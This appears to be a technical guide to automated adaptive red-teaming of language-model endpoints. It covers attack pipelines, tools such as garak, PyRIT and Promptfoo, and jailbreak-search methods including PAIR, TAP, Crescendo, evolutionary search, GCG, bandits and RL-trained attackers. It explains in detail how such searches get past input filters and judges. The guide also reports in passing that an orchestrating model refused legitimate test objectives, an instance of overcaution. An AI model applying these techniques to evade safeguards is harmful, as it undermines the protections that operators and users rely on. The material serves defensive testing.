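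Seed inputs can come from public attack sets, the tester or a model, and their variety matters more than their number. Fifty seeds that all tell the assistant to ignore its instructions will probably match the same signature, so the run would begin with fifty identical block messages that provide very little information.

### The loop in the middle

Nasr and colleagues describe an adaptive attack as an optimisation loop with four steps in each round, which they abbreviate to "PSSU". The initials fit propose, score, select and update. In the pipeline, generation and transforms propose inputs, while delivery and scoring measure how far each one got. Selection picks the attempts worth keeping, and the update changes whatever produces the next batch, which could be the examples in an attacker model's prompt, a pool of inputs or the attacker model's weights, depending on the method. Nasr and colleagues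 apply the same scheme to people who revise their prompts by hand.

Suppose an attacker model proposes three inputs for the bookshop's spoiler objective. The filter blocks the first, a demand for the killer's name. The second, a request for a full plot summary, reaches the model, which declines. The third requests a quiz about the characters, and the model writes one whose answers rule out four of the six suspects. The judge scores the attempts 0, 0.2 and 0.6. The run keeps the quiz request and adds a note to the attacker model's prompt that the assistant withholds the killer's name but reveals facts that help identify the killer. The next batch contains requests for narrower quizzes.

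The main choice in generation is the attacker model. Some models refuse to write attacks, while others comply but drift from the objective, perhaps by asking about the thriller's themes, which the assistant will readily discuss.

Transforms then change the form of each input. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), a paper from the security firm Dreadnode, distinguishes fixed computations, such as Base64 encoding, from rewrites that need a language model, such as translation. Fixed computations are fast and repeatable, while model-written versions read more naturally. Either kind can get an input past the filter but make the attack less likely to work on the model. For example, the assistant may misread an encoded question and reply about something else, and the tester may then wrongly conclude that the endpoint resisted the attack.

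Delivery should follow the route a real attacker would use, so an indirect injection has to go into a book review rather than the customer's message. The tester also chooses between a fresh session for each attempt and one long conversation. The usual failure is to mistake an error for a refusal. A time-out or a "too many requests" message contains no spoiler, so a simple judge will record it as a successful defence.

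A yes-or-no verdict may be enough for the final report, but a loop works better with graded scores because the early rounds may contain no successes. On a filtered endpoint, the tester should record the filter's decision separately from the judge's verdict, since the filter bypass rate depends on the filter's decision and the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the judge's verdict. A loop that optimises against a judge will also tend to find the judge's mistakes.

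Selection requires choosing how many attempts to keep. Keeping only the best one makes progress quickly but can limit the run to a single idea, such as increasingly narrow quizzes. Keeping many attempts uses more of the attempt budget.

A scanner that sends a fixed list of static attacks doesn't use the endpoint's responses to choose its next inputs. If one signature blocks the first hundred inputs because they share a phrase, the scanner still sends the next hundred with the same phrase. Adding transforms doesn't make it adaptive, because the tester could still write down every input before contacting the endpoint, even if a hundred prompts in five encodings give 500 inputs.

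Fixed lists are better than adaptive runs for comparing versions of a filter. If the bookshop's filter blocks 80% of a list in May and 90% of the same list in June, the inputs can't explain the change. An adaptive run sends different inputs each time, so a fall in its success rate could come from a better filter or from chance in the attacker's search. An operator with the resources for both should run both and report the results separately.

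### From successes to findings

A loop produces near-copies because each round varies whatever did well in the last one. Forty quizzes that reveal the killer count as forty successful attempts, but the bookshop has only one fault to repair. This doesn't affect the ASR, which counts an objective once however many inputs achieve it. The tester has to decide which successes count as the same finding. Grouping them by wording separates paraphrases and exaggerates the number of findings, while grouping them by objective can hide that a quiz and a translated request got past different layers.

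People then check the judge's decisions. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that a model acting as judge can overestimate severity, for example by counting a partial answer full of safety disclaimers as a complete jailbreak. Their platform lets a reviewer change the label and recalculates the totals. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring. Reviewing only the successes can lower the success rate but never raise it, so a tester who wants an unbiased figure also has to read a sample of the failures.

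The report on a run should give the objectives, the attacker's access, the maximum number of attempts, the versions tested and the transcript behind each finding. The tester also has to decide who receives the successful inputs and the replies. The Dreadnode paper includes harmful outputs from Meta's model, and Dheekonda told Help Net Security (*AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*) that he had not coordinated disclosure with Meta before publication. An operator needs the exact inputs to fix the flaws, but other readers can usually judge a test without them.

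The retest should replay the saved inputs and also include a new adaptive run, because a new signature for "quiz" would block the saved inputs but not a request for a crossword.

### garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo

Three open-source tools cover much of this pipeline. NVIDIA maintains garak, Microsoft maintains PyRIT, and Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI, according to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), last updated on 9 November. An operator who uses Promptfoo to compare an OpenAI model with a competitor's should mention who owns the tool.

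Some component names in garak are misleading. A *generator* is the plugin that connects to the model under test. *Probes* supply the attack inputs, and *buffs* alter them. *Detectors* look for a particular failure in the output, an *evaluator* handles the results, and a *harness* runs the whole sequence. Dheekonda and colleagues say that generators create the test prompts, but according to garak's documentation, probes do this. NVIDIA's *View Probes and Other Plugins* lists a Base64 buff, which corresponds to the transform stage. NVIDIA also uses garak in its NeMo Auditor product.

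By default, garak's harness runs a list of probes and applies each probe's recommended detectors to the output, so any adaptation has to happen inside a probe. The developers describe garak as combining static, dynamic and adaptive probes, so readers can't tell from "we ran garak" alone whether anything adapted. According to garak's *Writing a Probe*, probe writers should declare each probe's goal, the behaviour it tries to elicit and whether default scans should include it. Testers who rely on default scans should check which probes those scans leave out.

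PyRIT is a Python framework that security teams use to script their own attacks. Dheekonda, who helped create it, and his co-authors describe three parts that correspond to pipeline stages. Attack strategies generate and revise prompts, converters transform them, and scorers return a true-or-false verdict, a category or a rating on a scale. Strategies such as Crescendo, which gradually escalates a conversation, are adaptive because they choose each message based on earlier replies. A PyRIT script that converts a list of prompts and sends each one once is static.

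A Promptfoo configuration file names the endpoint, which Promptfoo calls a provider, and defines the tests. Plugins generate attack inputs, and the tool grades the replies automatically. Promptfoo sends test cases written into the file unchanged on every run. Generated inputs may be new, but they are adaptive only if the configuration feeds the endpoint's replies back to whatever writes the next input. If a plugin generates 200 attacks before Promptfoo sends the first one, the replies can't influence any of them.

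The tools also change quickly. The May 2026 paper lists 45 attack strategies and 450 transforms for Dreadnode's commercial platform, while a later comparison by Agent Security Index lists more than 70 strategies and 600 transforms. Two runs of the same product half a year apart may therefore use different attacks.

### The eight phases of OWASP's manual

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, dated 20 October 2026, covers a whole engagement, including work that people do by hand. In July, when a draft was open for comment, NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described each phase. The phases roughly match the stages of an automated run as follows.

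| OWASP phase | Matching stages |
|---|---|
| Planning | Authorisation and scope, objectives |
| Reconnaissance | Description of the target |
| Attack surface mapping | Description of the target, choice of entry points |
| Exploitation | Seed inputs, generation, transforms, delivery, selection and revision |
| Persistence | None |
| Impact assessment | Part of human review |
| Reporting | Scoring, removal of duplicates, report |
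| Remediation | Repairs and retest |

Nearly all of the loop falls within the exploitation phase. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a separate guide, similarly treats test execution as a single step after four preparation steps. A team can therefore follow the manual's phases with a fixed list of attacks, so if it reports following them, it still has to state whether the attacks adapted.

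In the persistence phase, as NeuralTrust describes it, the tester examines whether a compromise survives beyond one chat session, for instance by corrupting an agent's memory. If the bookshop's assistant remembers customers' preferences, an instruction planted today might affect next week's recommendations. An automated run can easily miss this, because a loop that starts a clean session for every attempt and judges only the immediate reply would never detect it.

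For remediation, the draft pairs each confirmed exploit with a detection rule and adds the successful attacks to the automated tests that run whenever developers change the software. These tests cover the replay half of a retest but not the other half, a new adaptive run.

### An agent that assembles the pipeline

An operator gives Dreadnode's agent an objective in ordinary language. The agent then picks an attack method, transforms and scorers, writes a Python script that combines them, runs the script and saves the results.

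Dheekonda and colleagues tested the agent on Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, with 68 objectives covering harmful content and fairness and bias. It used Crescendo and two search methods, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) and Graph of Attacks with Pruning (GAP), which also revise their inputs. It combined these attacks with five transform settings, one of which left the input unchanged. The agent ran 674 attacks, totaling 7,727 trials, in about three hours, and Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of about 85%.

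The 85% rate depends on a generous definition of success, since it equals the platform's 573 recorded findings divided by its 674 attacks. A stricter count would include only the 401 attacks (59.5%) labelled as jailbreaks in the same results table, which also lists 20 partial results and 253 refusals. There were 421 findings rated medium, high or critical, the same number as the jailbreaks and partial results combined. The other 152 findings, all of low severity, therefore appear to be attacks that the judge labelled as refusals.

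Even the stricter figure isn't an ASR if ASR means the share of objectives achieved, because several attacks pursued the same objective. The paper also gives success rates of 100% for Crescendo and GAP and 96% for TAP. All three are higher than the overall rate of 85%, so they must measure something else, perhaps the share of objectives that each method achieved at least once.

The results for transforms are similarly hard to interpret. Dheekonda and colleagues report success rates of 100% for two transforms that give the model a role or persona, 80% for unchanged inputs and 75% for Base64. They suggest that the model has some resistance to encoded attacks, but it may also have decoded some of them badly, which would lower the success rate even without safety training. There were 1,020 possible combinations of the 68 objectives, three methods and five transform settings, and the agent left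 at least 346 untested. If the agent tended to choose promising combinations for some transforms and not for others, the rates aren't comparable.

The study's set-up lists only the model as the target, with no separate input filter, so operators can't use the results to estimate a filter bypass rate. Help Net Security adds that a result on a mid-size open model from April 2025 provides little evidence about current frontier systems. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged them, so the same blind spots may affect both jobs.

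Refusals were part of the reason for choosing Kimi. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the model directing the agent sometimes refuses to build a legitimate test because it classifies the operator's objective as harmful, and that strongly aligned models do this for subjects such as self-harm. Operators have to check for skipped objectives, because if the report omits them, the endpoint may look safe in areas that nobody tested.

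Dheekonda and colleagues take the three hours as confirmation that their agent reduces weeks of work to hours. They did not time an expert doing the same job with an ordinary library, and they acknowledge that a full assessment would take days. They also cite an earlier study of 214,271 attempts on 30 security challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. This is some evidence that automation helps, though people who automate may also be more skilled. Dheekonda says that skilled people still outperform the agent at long chains of reasoning, context-dependent social engineering and attacking new kinds of target.

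The time saved by automating attacks can be lost to reviewing the findings. At three minutes per finding, one person would need almost 29 hours to check the 573 findings from a three-hour run. Checking only the 232 that the platform rated critical would take more than 11 hours. Without this review, the operator would have only the judge's ratings of the platform's own attacks.

### Failures that spoil a run

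The Llama Scout run averaged about 43 trials a minute. If each trial needs one request, the same run would take almost 13 hours through a gateway that allows ten requests a minute. A pipeline that ignores the limit may also count rejected requests as failed attacks. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 attempts hit the limit and 60 of the other 600 succeed. The success rate per delivered attempt is 10%, but counting the rejected requests as failures would lower it to 6%. The operator can lift the limit for the test account, but the report should disclose this because an outside attacker would still face the limit.

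Akka's *Adaptive attacks*, the documentation for the software company's testing kit, also recommends limits for the tester. It gives twenty turns as a common limit for an adaptive attack and calls for a token budget on every experiment, since a loop can otherwise keep running and using tokens. The final log entry should distinguish a failed attack from a fault in the attack software.

Versions can change during a run or between a run and its retest, because a provider may update the model without changing its name or the operator's staff may edit the filter. The tester can check for such changes by sending the same few inputs at the start, middle and end of the run, and investigating if the replies shift. The tester also has to record the versions of the attacker model and judge. Published accounts of the Dreadnode study differ on this point, since the paper's configuration lists Kimi K2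 and Help Net Security's article names Kimi 2.5.

Random outputs make a single replay unreliable. An input that succeeds 30% of the time will fail a single replay 70% of the time, and the operator may conclude that an ineffective repair has worked. Ten replays would all fail only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Akka advises setting the attacker model's temperature, which controls its randomness, to zero when replaying some attacks. This helps, but it doesn't control the endpoint's randomness, and outputs can still vary at temperature zero, as they did with CASCADE's Llama 3 reviewer.

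A tester can avoid unlogged settings by saving everything that could affect an attempt. Dreadnode's software records every prompt, reply, transform and score automatically. A tester with simpler tools should keep at least the full conversation, the system prompt, the order of the transforms, the judge's instructions and the sampling settings. The maximum length of a reply is easy to overlook. If one run cuts the assistant off after 100 words and the next allows 500, the assistant may reach the killer's name only in the second run.

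## Adapting inputs during a run

The methods below adapt a red-teaming run by changing what the attacker model is asked to write, or which earlier attempts it receives as examples. Unlike reinforcement learning, they do not change the model's weights. They differ mainly in how much information they use from each attempt, and range from a random generator that ignores every result to a search that computes how each word of the input affects the output.

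Most of the well-known methods date from 2023 and 2024, and their published success rates were measured on models that have since been replaced. The methods are still used in current tools and as baselines for newer attacks.

### Random combinations

A run without feedback needs only a set of seed inputs and a rule for varying them. WildTeaming (Jiang et al., 2024) uses a list of harmful requests and a list of "tactics", which are short descriptions of ways to present a request, such as giving the model a role to play. For each attempt, it randomly draws a request and one or more tactics, regardless of earlier results, and instructs an attacker model to combine them.

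Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, ran this procedure 10,000 times against each of three open-weight models. It succeeded in 25.2% of attempts on Mistral-7B, 18.3% on Llama-3.3-70B and 8.8% on Llama-3-70B. These are shares of attempts, not of objectives. Each attempt took one call each to the attacker model, the target and the judge, and the method requires only the ability to send text and read the reply.

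Random variation is a stronger baseline than it looks, because repetition alone produces successes. If each attempt had an independent 8.8% chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. Real objectives vary in difficulty, and nearly every attempt fails on some of them. Even so, an adaptive attack's success within 50 attempts doesn't show that the adaptation helped unless the tester compares it with 50 random attempts on the same objectives.

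### Rewriting after each reply: PAIR

PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, adds the simplest kind of feedback. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, define the task as finding a prompt *P* for which

judge(*P*, *R*) = 1, where *R* is the target's reply to *P*.

The search repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model receives the objective and writes a candidate prompt, together with a short assessment of how it improves on earlier ones.
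2. The target receives the prompt in a fresh session and replies.
3. The judge marks the pair as a success (1) or a failure (0).
4. After a failure, the program adds the prompt, reply and verdict to the attacker model's conversation, and the attacker model writes another candidate.

PAIR needs only text access to the attacker and target models. The attacker model works from the whole history, while the target receives only the current prompt.

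Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel for each objective and stopped each after three prompts, for a maximum of 90 queries. They found that many short conversations generally worked better than a few long ones. Up to 30 of the 90 prompts are first attempts, written before any feedback. A tester who uses PAIR should log the step at which each success occurred, because a success at step one involved no adaptation to feedback.

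In the July 2024 revision of the paper, PAIR achieved 88% of 100 objectives on Vicuna-13B, 48% on GPT-4, 4% on Llama-2 and none on Claude 2. The "twenty queries" in the title is optimistic, because successful attacks averaged fewer than twenty on only two of the six models where PAIR succeeded at all, and those averages exclude failures. On GPT-4, a success took 23.7 queries on average. If each failure used all 90 allowed queries, the average per objective was about 58, which is the better figure for planning a run.

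PAIR now serves more as a pattern to follow than as a preferred tool. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls it a general red-teaming template, and papers on newer attacks use it as a baseline.

### Branching and pruning: TAP

PAIR's parallel conversations share no information, so a run can devote as much effort to a hopeless line of attack as to a promising one. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which compares the lines and drops the weaker ones.

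In each round, the attacker model writes four variants of every surviving attempt. An evaluator model discards variants whose request no longer matches the objective. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator rates each reply from 1 to 10. The search ends when a reply scores 10 or after ten rounds. Until then, the program keeps the ten highest-scoring attempts for the next round.

These settings allow at most 4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340 queries per objective, but the evaluator removes many variants before they reach the target. On Llama-2, TAP averaged only 66 queries per objective even though 96% of its searches failed. The check adds calls to the evaluator but reduces calls to the target, which helps when a gateway limits the tester's requests.

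Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of 50 objectives with a mean of 28.8 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with a mean of 39.6. The evaluator that guided TAP also judged these results, which may favour TAP. When Mehrotra and colleagues labelled the replies by hand, without knowing which method had produced them, the gap narrowed, with TAP at 74% and PAIR at 60%. TAP was still ahead on every model they tested.

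They also removed parts of TAP to find out what each contributed, using GPT-4-Turbo as the target:

| Version | Objectives achieved | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| No check for off-topic variants | 72% | 55.4 |
| One variant per attempt, repeated up to 40 times | 48% | 33.1 |

Branching accounts for most of the success, and discarding off-topic variants for most of the savings. The version that kept them also succeeded less often, probably because off-topic attempts sometimes took all ten places, leaving none for useful ones.

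In one experiment, Mehrotra and colleagues placed Llama Guard, a learned detector, after each model and replaced any reply it classified as unsafe with a stock refusal. TAP still achieved 84% of the objectives on GPT-4, with a mean of 27.2 queries. They did not test a fixed-signature filter on the input. The search would begin with less information there, because a blocked prompt produces no reply from the model.

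TAP remains in use. It was one of the three attack methods available to Dreadnode's agent, and *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) builds on it. The paper describes TAP as beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each step.

### Escalation over several turns: Crescendo

PAIR and TAP look for a single message that achieves the objective, whereas Crescendo (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024, *Great, Now Write an Article About That*) spreads the attack over a conversation. It begins with a harmless question on a related topic, then asks for slightly more each time, referring to what the target has just written. The user's messages may hardly mention the objective, because the target's replies supply most of the content.

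A filter that checks each message separately may miss the attack, because every message in the conversation may be free of signatures. A score for the whole conversation, such as the one in *Peak + Accumulation*, uses more information, but it is still zero if no pattern ever matches. An output filter has a better chance of catching the attack, since the forbidden content must eventually appear in a reply.

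The version of Crescendo in current use scores each reply numerically and can recover from refusals. *PsychoPass* (2026), a study of multi-turn attacks, ran it through PyRIT. After every turn, a judge rated from 0 to 1 how fully the reply met the objective. The attack succeeded if the rating reached 0.8 within eight turns and failed otherwise. When the target refused, the attacker could backtrack and try another route without restarting the conversation, up to twice per attack.

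Eight turns is far fewer than PAIR's 90 queries, but each request normally includes the conversation so far, so the later ones use far more tokens. Backtracking depends on the interface. If an API expects the caller to send the full conversation every time, the tester can leave out the refused exchange. A chat service that stores the conversation itself may not allow that. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, note that models that keep no history, or only a short one, resist Crescendo better.

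A version of an adaptive attack may adapt very little. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), which tests whether models have really lost knowledge that developers tried to remove, used a five-turn version of Crescendo. Four turns came from a bank of prepared prompts, and the fifth was a fixed multiple-choice question. The program could replace at most two prompts in response to refusals. This design was reasonable for comparing models on the same questions, but it was close to a static attack.

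### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidates, alters some of them, scores the results and uses the better ones to produce the next batch. Early versions borrowed heavily from older optimisation methods. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) describes a genetic algorithm by Lapid and colleagues that searched for one prompt to work across many requests, without access to the target's weights. GPTFuzz, from 2023, used language models to write the variants but, according to Mehrotra and colleagues, needed working jailbreaks as seeds. This is a handicap on a filtered endpoint, because signature authors collect known jailbreaks and a whole pool of them may start out blocked.

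Nasr and colleagues used a more developed version of this idea, a search attack, against most of the twelve defences they tested. In this attack, a controller stores the candidates, a mutator writes new ones, and a scorer rates them.

The controller uses the MAP-Elites algorithm. It sorts candidates into a grid by length and by how much they differ from others, and keeps only the best candidate in each cell. A short candidate with a middling score can therefore survive even if every long one scores higher, which prevents the search from settling on a single idea too early. The controller also keeps several separate pools, called islands.

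The mutator is a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its prompt contains the attacker's goal and a sample of past attempts, some the best in their cells and others random, with their scores and feedback. The scorer sends each new candidate to the target, records what happened and gets a rating from 1 to 10 from a critic model. The mutator then receives the text and the number. In the tests on detectors, it also received the detector's confidence score and its decision to flag or pass the input.

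Nasr and colleagues limited each search to 800 queries. Across their combinations of models and defences, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, excluding failed searches. Progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. Results also varied a lot between runs, so an operator limited to 800 queries might do better with four searches of 200 than one search of 800, although Nasr and colleagues didn't test this.

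They doubt that the choice of evolutionary algorithm matters much, though a simpler single-pool version did worse in a few settings. They kept MAP-Elites without tuning it. Someone judging a test can learn more from what information the mutator received than from which algorithm was used.

### Gradient search: GCG

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the 2023 attack with a budget of 256,000 queries mentioned earlier, gets the most detailed feedback of all. It appends a suffix *s* to a request *x* and tries to make the model begin its reply with a chosen text *y*, such as an agreement to help. It does this by reducing the loss

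*L*(*s*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*),

which is small when the model gives *y* a high probability. The gradient of *L* estimates which changes to the suffix would reduce the loss. At each step, the program tests a batch of candidate replacements on the model and keeps the most promising.

Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so an outside tester has to run GCG on an open-weight model and hope that the suffix also works on the endpoint. In tests by Mehrotra and colleagues, suffixes found on Vicuna worked for 4 of 50 objectives on GPT-3.5-Turbo and for none on GPT-4. The researchers suggest that developers may have already updated those models to resist GCG.

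Published success rates for GCG depend heavily on the set-up. Mehrotra and colleagues list rates of 98% on Vicuna and 54% on Llama-2, taken from an earlier version of the PAIR paper. The July 2024 revision gives 56% and 2%. The two sets of figures come from different objectives and judges.

GCG is also poorly suited to attacking a fixed-signature filter. Its suffix usually looks like gibberish, which a perplexity filter can detect, and the original request stays in the input, so any signature that matched it before will still match. A regular expression doesn't produce a score with a gradient, so an attacker can't add it to the loss. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. They used GCG against only one of the twelve defences they tested.

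### Learning which combinations work

These adaptive searches normally start from scratch for each objective. If a role-play works on the bookshop's assistant for one thriller, the next search begins without that information. Adaptive Instruction Composition, which Zymet and colleagues developed at the US bank Capital One, carries what it learns from one objective to the next.

The method uses WildTeaming's lists of about 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics. Pairing one request with one tactic gives roughly 672 million combinations, and adding a second tactic gives more than 8 trillion. No run can try more than a tiny fraction of these, so it has to predict which untested combinations are worth trying.

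The predictions come from a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options using a description of each and receives only the outcome of the option it chose. In every trial, the program draws 500 random combinations of a request and a tactic. It represents each text as ten numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. A neural network with 2,201 weights takes the 20 numbers for each combination and predicts its chance of success. The attacker model then writes an attack from the chosen combination, the target replies, and a judge returns 1 or 0. The program updates the neural network after each trial but never changes the attacker model.

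Always choosing the highest prediction would trap the run in whatever worked first. The program instead uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random value for each combination,

*r* ~ N(*μ*, *σ*²), with *μ* = *f*(*x*) and *σ*² = *λ* *g*ᵀ*U*⁻¹*g*,

and chooses the combination with the largest *r*. Here *f*(*x*) is the network's prediction, *g* is the gradient of that prediction with respect to the network's weights, and *U* accumulates the gradients of combinations already tried. A combination unlike any earlier one has a large variance *σ*², so it sometimes wins despite a mediocre prediction. The setting *λ* controls how quickly this uncertainty shrinks as results come in. Zymet and colleagues tested a "subtle" version with *λ* = 1, which keeps exploring, and an "aggressive" version with *λ* = 0.1 or 0.01, which soon concentrates on what works.

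They ran 10,000 trials for each method and target, using Mixtral-8x7B as the attacker model and Llama Guard 2 as the judge. The table gives the number of successful attempts, followed by the number of different requests among them.

| Target | Random combination | Subtle bandit | Aggressive bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,521 / 2,408 | 3,626 / 3,021 | 5,673 / 2,613 |
| Llama-3-70B | 876 / 864 | 1,552 / 1,321 | 4,500 / 1,052 |
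| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,830 / 1,763 | 2,465 / 2,240 | 5,579 / 1,900 |

The aggressive version had 2.3 to 5.1 times as many successes as random combination. The subtle version had 1.3 to 1.8 times as many, so the claim that the method more than doubles success holds only for the aggressive version.

The ranking changes if a tester counts distinct requests rather than total successes. On Llama-3-70B, the aggressive bandit had five times as many successes as random combination but covered only 22% more requests, while the subtle bandit covered 53% more. The program never reuses a successful combination, but it can pair the same request with another tactic, and the aggressive version did this often. Its successes were also more alike in wording and leaned towards medical and health topics. The aggressive version is therefore more useful to a developer who wants many examples of one weakness than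 to an operator who wants to know how many weaknesses there are.

Giving the attacker model three tactics at once increased the variety of its successes. On Mistral-7B, an aggressive bandit with three tactics succeeded 5,414 times across 3,663 requests, more requests than either version covered with one tactic.

The method elicited every behaviour in HarmBench, a public set of harmful behaviours, from Mistral-7B and 93.4% of them from Llama-3-70B. For the same two models, Zymet and colleagues list 52.5% and 21.5% for PAIR, and 62.5% and 24.4% for TAP. The budgets behind these figures are very different. The bandit had trained for 10,000 trials against the same target before the test. Zymet and colleagues then froze it and allowed up to 150 attempts for each behaviour, stopping at the first success. They copied the competing figures from an earlier paper and include no result for random combination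 with 150 attempts, which would show how much the bandit's choices added.

A 10,000-trial run took 10 to 12 hours and between 70 and 120 GPU hours, depending on the target. The random runs took about as long, because the language models do most of the computing in both kinds of run. On a live endpoint that allows ten requests a minute, the same number of attempts would take almost 17 hours.

A tester can avoid some of that by training the bandit on a different model. The aggressive version of a bandit trained on Mistral-7B succeeded in 25.4% of attempts on Llama-3-70B without further training. That was well below the 45.0% for one trained on Llama-3-70B itself, but almost three times the random rate. All the targets were open-weight models with no separate input filter, so these results don't show how well a bandit would transfer to a filtered endpoint.

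### What a score adds to a yes-or-no signal

Suppose the bookshop's owner tells the assistant never to write the word MARIGOLD, and a tester tries to make it write the word. The word is harmless, and the judge can check for it automatically. The shop's filter gives each input a risk score from 0 to 100 and blocks anything above 50. The judge rates replies from 1, for a refusal, to 10, for the complete word, with scores in between for partial results, such as some of its letters.

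In each round, an attacker model writes three candidates. After the first round, it writes variants of the best candidate so far. The scores are invented.

| Round | Candidate | Variant of | Filter's risk score | Filter's decision | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | seed | 95 | block | none |
| 1 | B | seed | 65 | block | none |
| 1 | C | seed | 90 | block | none |
| 2 | D | B | 60 | block | none |
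| 2 | E | B | 45 | pass | 4 |
| 2 | F | B | 75 | block | none |
| 3 | G | E | 40 | pass | 10 |
| 3 | H | E | 55 | block | none |
| 3 | I | E | 20 | pass | 1 |

The filter blocks all three candidates in the first round. A tester who can read the risk scores continues with B, which came closest to passing. Without the scores, the tester knows only that all three were blocked and has a one-in-three chance of picking B.

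Guessing which input to vary can greatly reduce the tester's chance of success. Suppose that a variant of B has a one-in-three chance of passing, while a variant of A or C has a one-in-twenty chance. If the tester tries three variants of B, there is a 70% chance that at least one passes, compared with 33% if the tester picks A, B or C at random and tries three variants of it.

Candidate I has the lowest risk score in the table, but the assistant refused it. An input can get a lower risk score from the filter because it has lost the part that made the attack work, so the search needs the judge's score as well.

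Nasr and colleagues argue that a search with only a yes-or-no result can't detect progress and becomes essentially random, so they added the written feedback and the critic's ratings. Mehrotra and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. When they replaced TAP's ten-point ratings with yes-or-no verdicts, its success rate on GPT-4-Turbo went from 84% to 86%, a difference of one objective out of 50, and the number of queries hardly changed.

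Two features of TAP probably explain the result. Its attacker model receives the target's replies as well as the ratings, and a partial answer or a worded refusal contains far more information than a number. The ratings also have little effect in a short search, because TAP starts discarding attempts by score only when more than ten survive. That can't happen before the second round, after as many as 20 queries, and searches on GPT-4-Turbo ended after about 22 queries on average.

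An input filter removes the first of these advantages because its stock message gives the attacker model only a yes-or-no signal. Yes-or-no results can still guide a search if there are enough of them. Zymet and colleagues' bandit learned only from such results, but it had thousands of trials and a way to apply each result to similar combinations.

Incorrect feedback harms an adaptive attack more than coarse feedback does. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5-Turbo as TAP's evaluator, the success rate on GPT-4-Turbo dropped from 84% to 4%. The weaker evaluator repeatedly misclassified failed attempts as successes, which ended the search after about four queries. A low success rate can therefore result from a bad evaluator as easily as from a good defence.

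Operators who test their own endpoint can usually give the search a better signal than an outsider gets. A simple list of regular expressions has no risk score, but its log can record which rule matched, which may help an attacker model more than a score would. The test report should state that the search had this information. If the search still fails, the filter has passed a harder test than most outsiders could run. If it succeeds, the tester can repeat the run with only the stock message as feedback to estimate how much harder the attack is from outside.

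### Choosing a method

The query limits below come from the studies described above, and a tester can change them.

| Method | Access needed | Feedback used | Query limit | Variety of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random combination | Text | None | Any | Wide, if the lists are |
| PAIR | Text | Reply and yes-or-no verdict | 90 per objective | Moderate, from 30 separate starts |
| TAP | Text | Reply and rating | 340 per objective | Moderate, narrowing each round |
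| Crescendo | Text, over several turns | Reply and rating after each turn | 8 turns, with up to 2 backtracks | Low within one conversation |
| Evolutionary search | Text, plus filter scores if available | Reply, comments and rating | 800 per objective | Wide, if the pool preserves it |
| GCG | Model weights | Gradient and loss | About 256,000 per objective | Low, and easy to recognise |
| Adaptive Instruction Composition | Text | Yes-or-no verdict | 10,000 per run, shared by all objectives | Adjustable |

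TAP is a sensible first choice for a handful of objectives and a strict request limit, since it checks candidate prompts before sending them to the target. PAIR is simpler to run in parallel and easier to explain in a report. Either one needs a small change for a filtered endpoint. The feedback to the attacker model should indicate when the filter, rather than the target model, blocked an attempt. Otherwise, the attacker model may use all its requests trying to overcome a refusal that the target model never made.

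An operator whose filter examines one message at a time should add Crescendo, because the single-message methods can't reveal that weakness. Evolutionary search makes sense when the tester can send several hundred queries per objective and feed the filter's scores back to the mutator. Adaptive Instruction Composition suits a large test with hundreds of objectives, but the work of setting it up is hard to justify for five thrillers. If the aim is to find different faults, it is preferable to use it with the subtle setting or several tactics.

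GCG is worth running only if the operator hosts the model and wants to know what an attacker with a copy of the weights could do. In every other case, the tester should use part of the budget to try random combinations, with the same objectives and number of attempts as the adaptive run. The tester can then report the benefit of adapting separately from the benefit of making many attempts.

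## Training an attacker model before the run

The bandit in Adaptive Instruction Composition uses results from earlier objectives on later ones, but the model that writes the attacks does not change. Reinforcement learning can train that model. The attacker model writes an input, the target replies, a judge assigns the reply a reward, and the training program adjusts the attacker's weights so that it writes rewarded inputs more often. After thousands of repetitions, the attacker may need only one or two attempts per objective, because most of the trial and error happened during training.

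### The reward and the update

The training program looks for an attacker *π* that maximises

*J*(*π*) = E[*r*(*p*)] + *λ* E[*d*(*p*)].

Here *p* is an input that the attacker writes for an objective drawn from the training set. The reward *r*(*p*) is 1 if the judge counts the reply as a success and 0 otherwise, so its expected value E[*r*(*p*)] is the attacker's success rate per attempt. The optional second term adds a bonus *d*(*p*), weighted by *λ*, for differing from other attacks.

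Most recent work uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of inputs for the same objective, and the program compares each input's reward with the group's average:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

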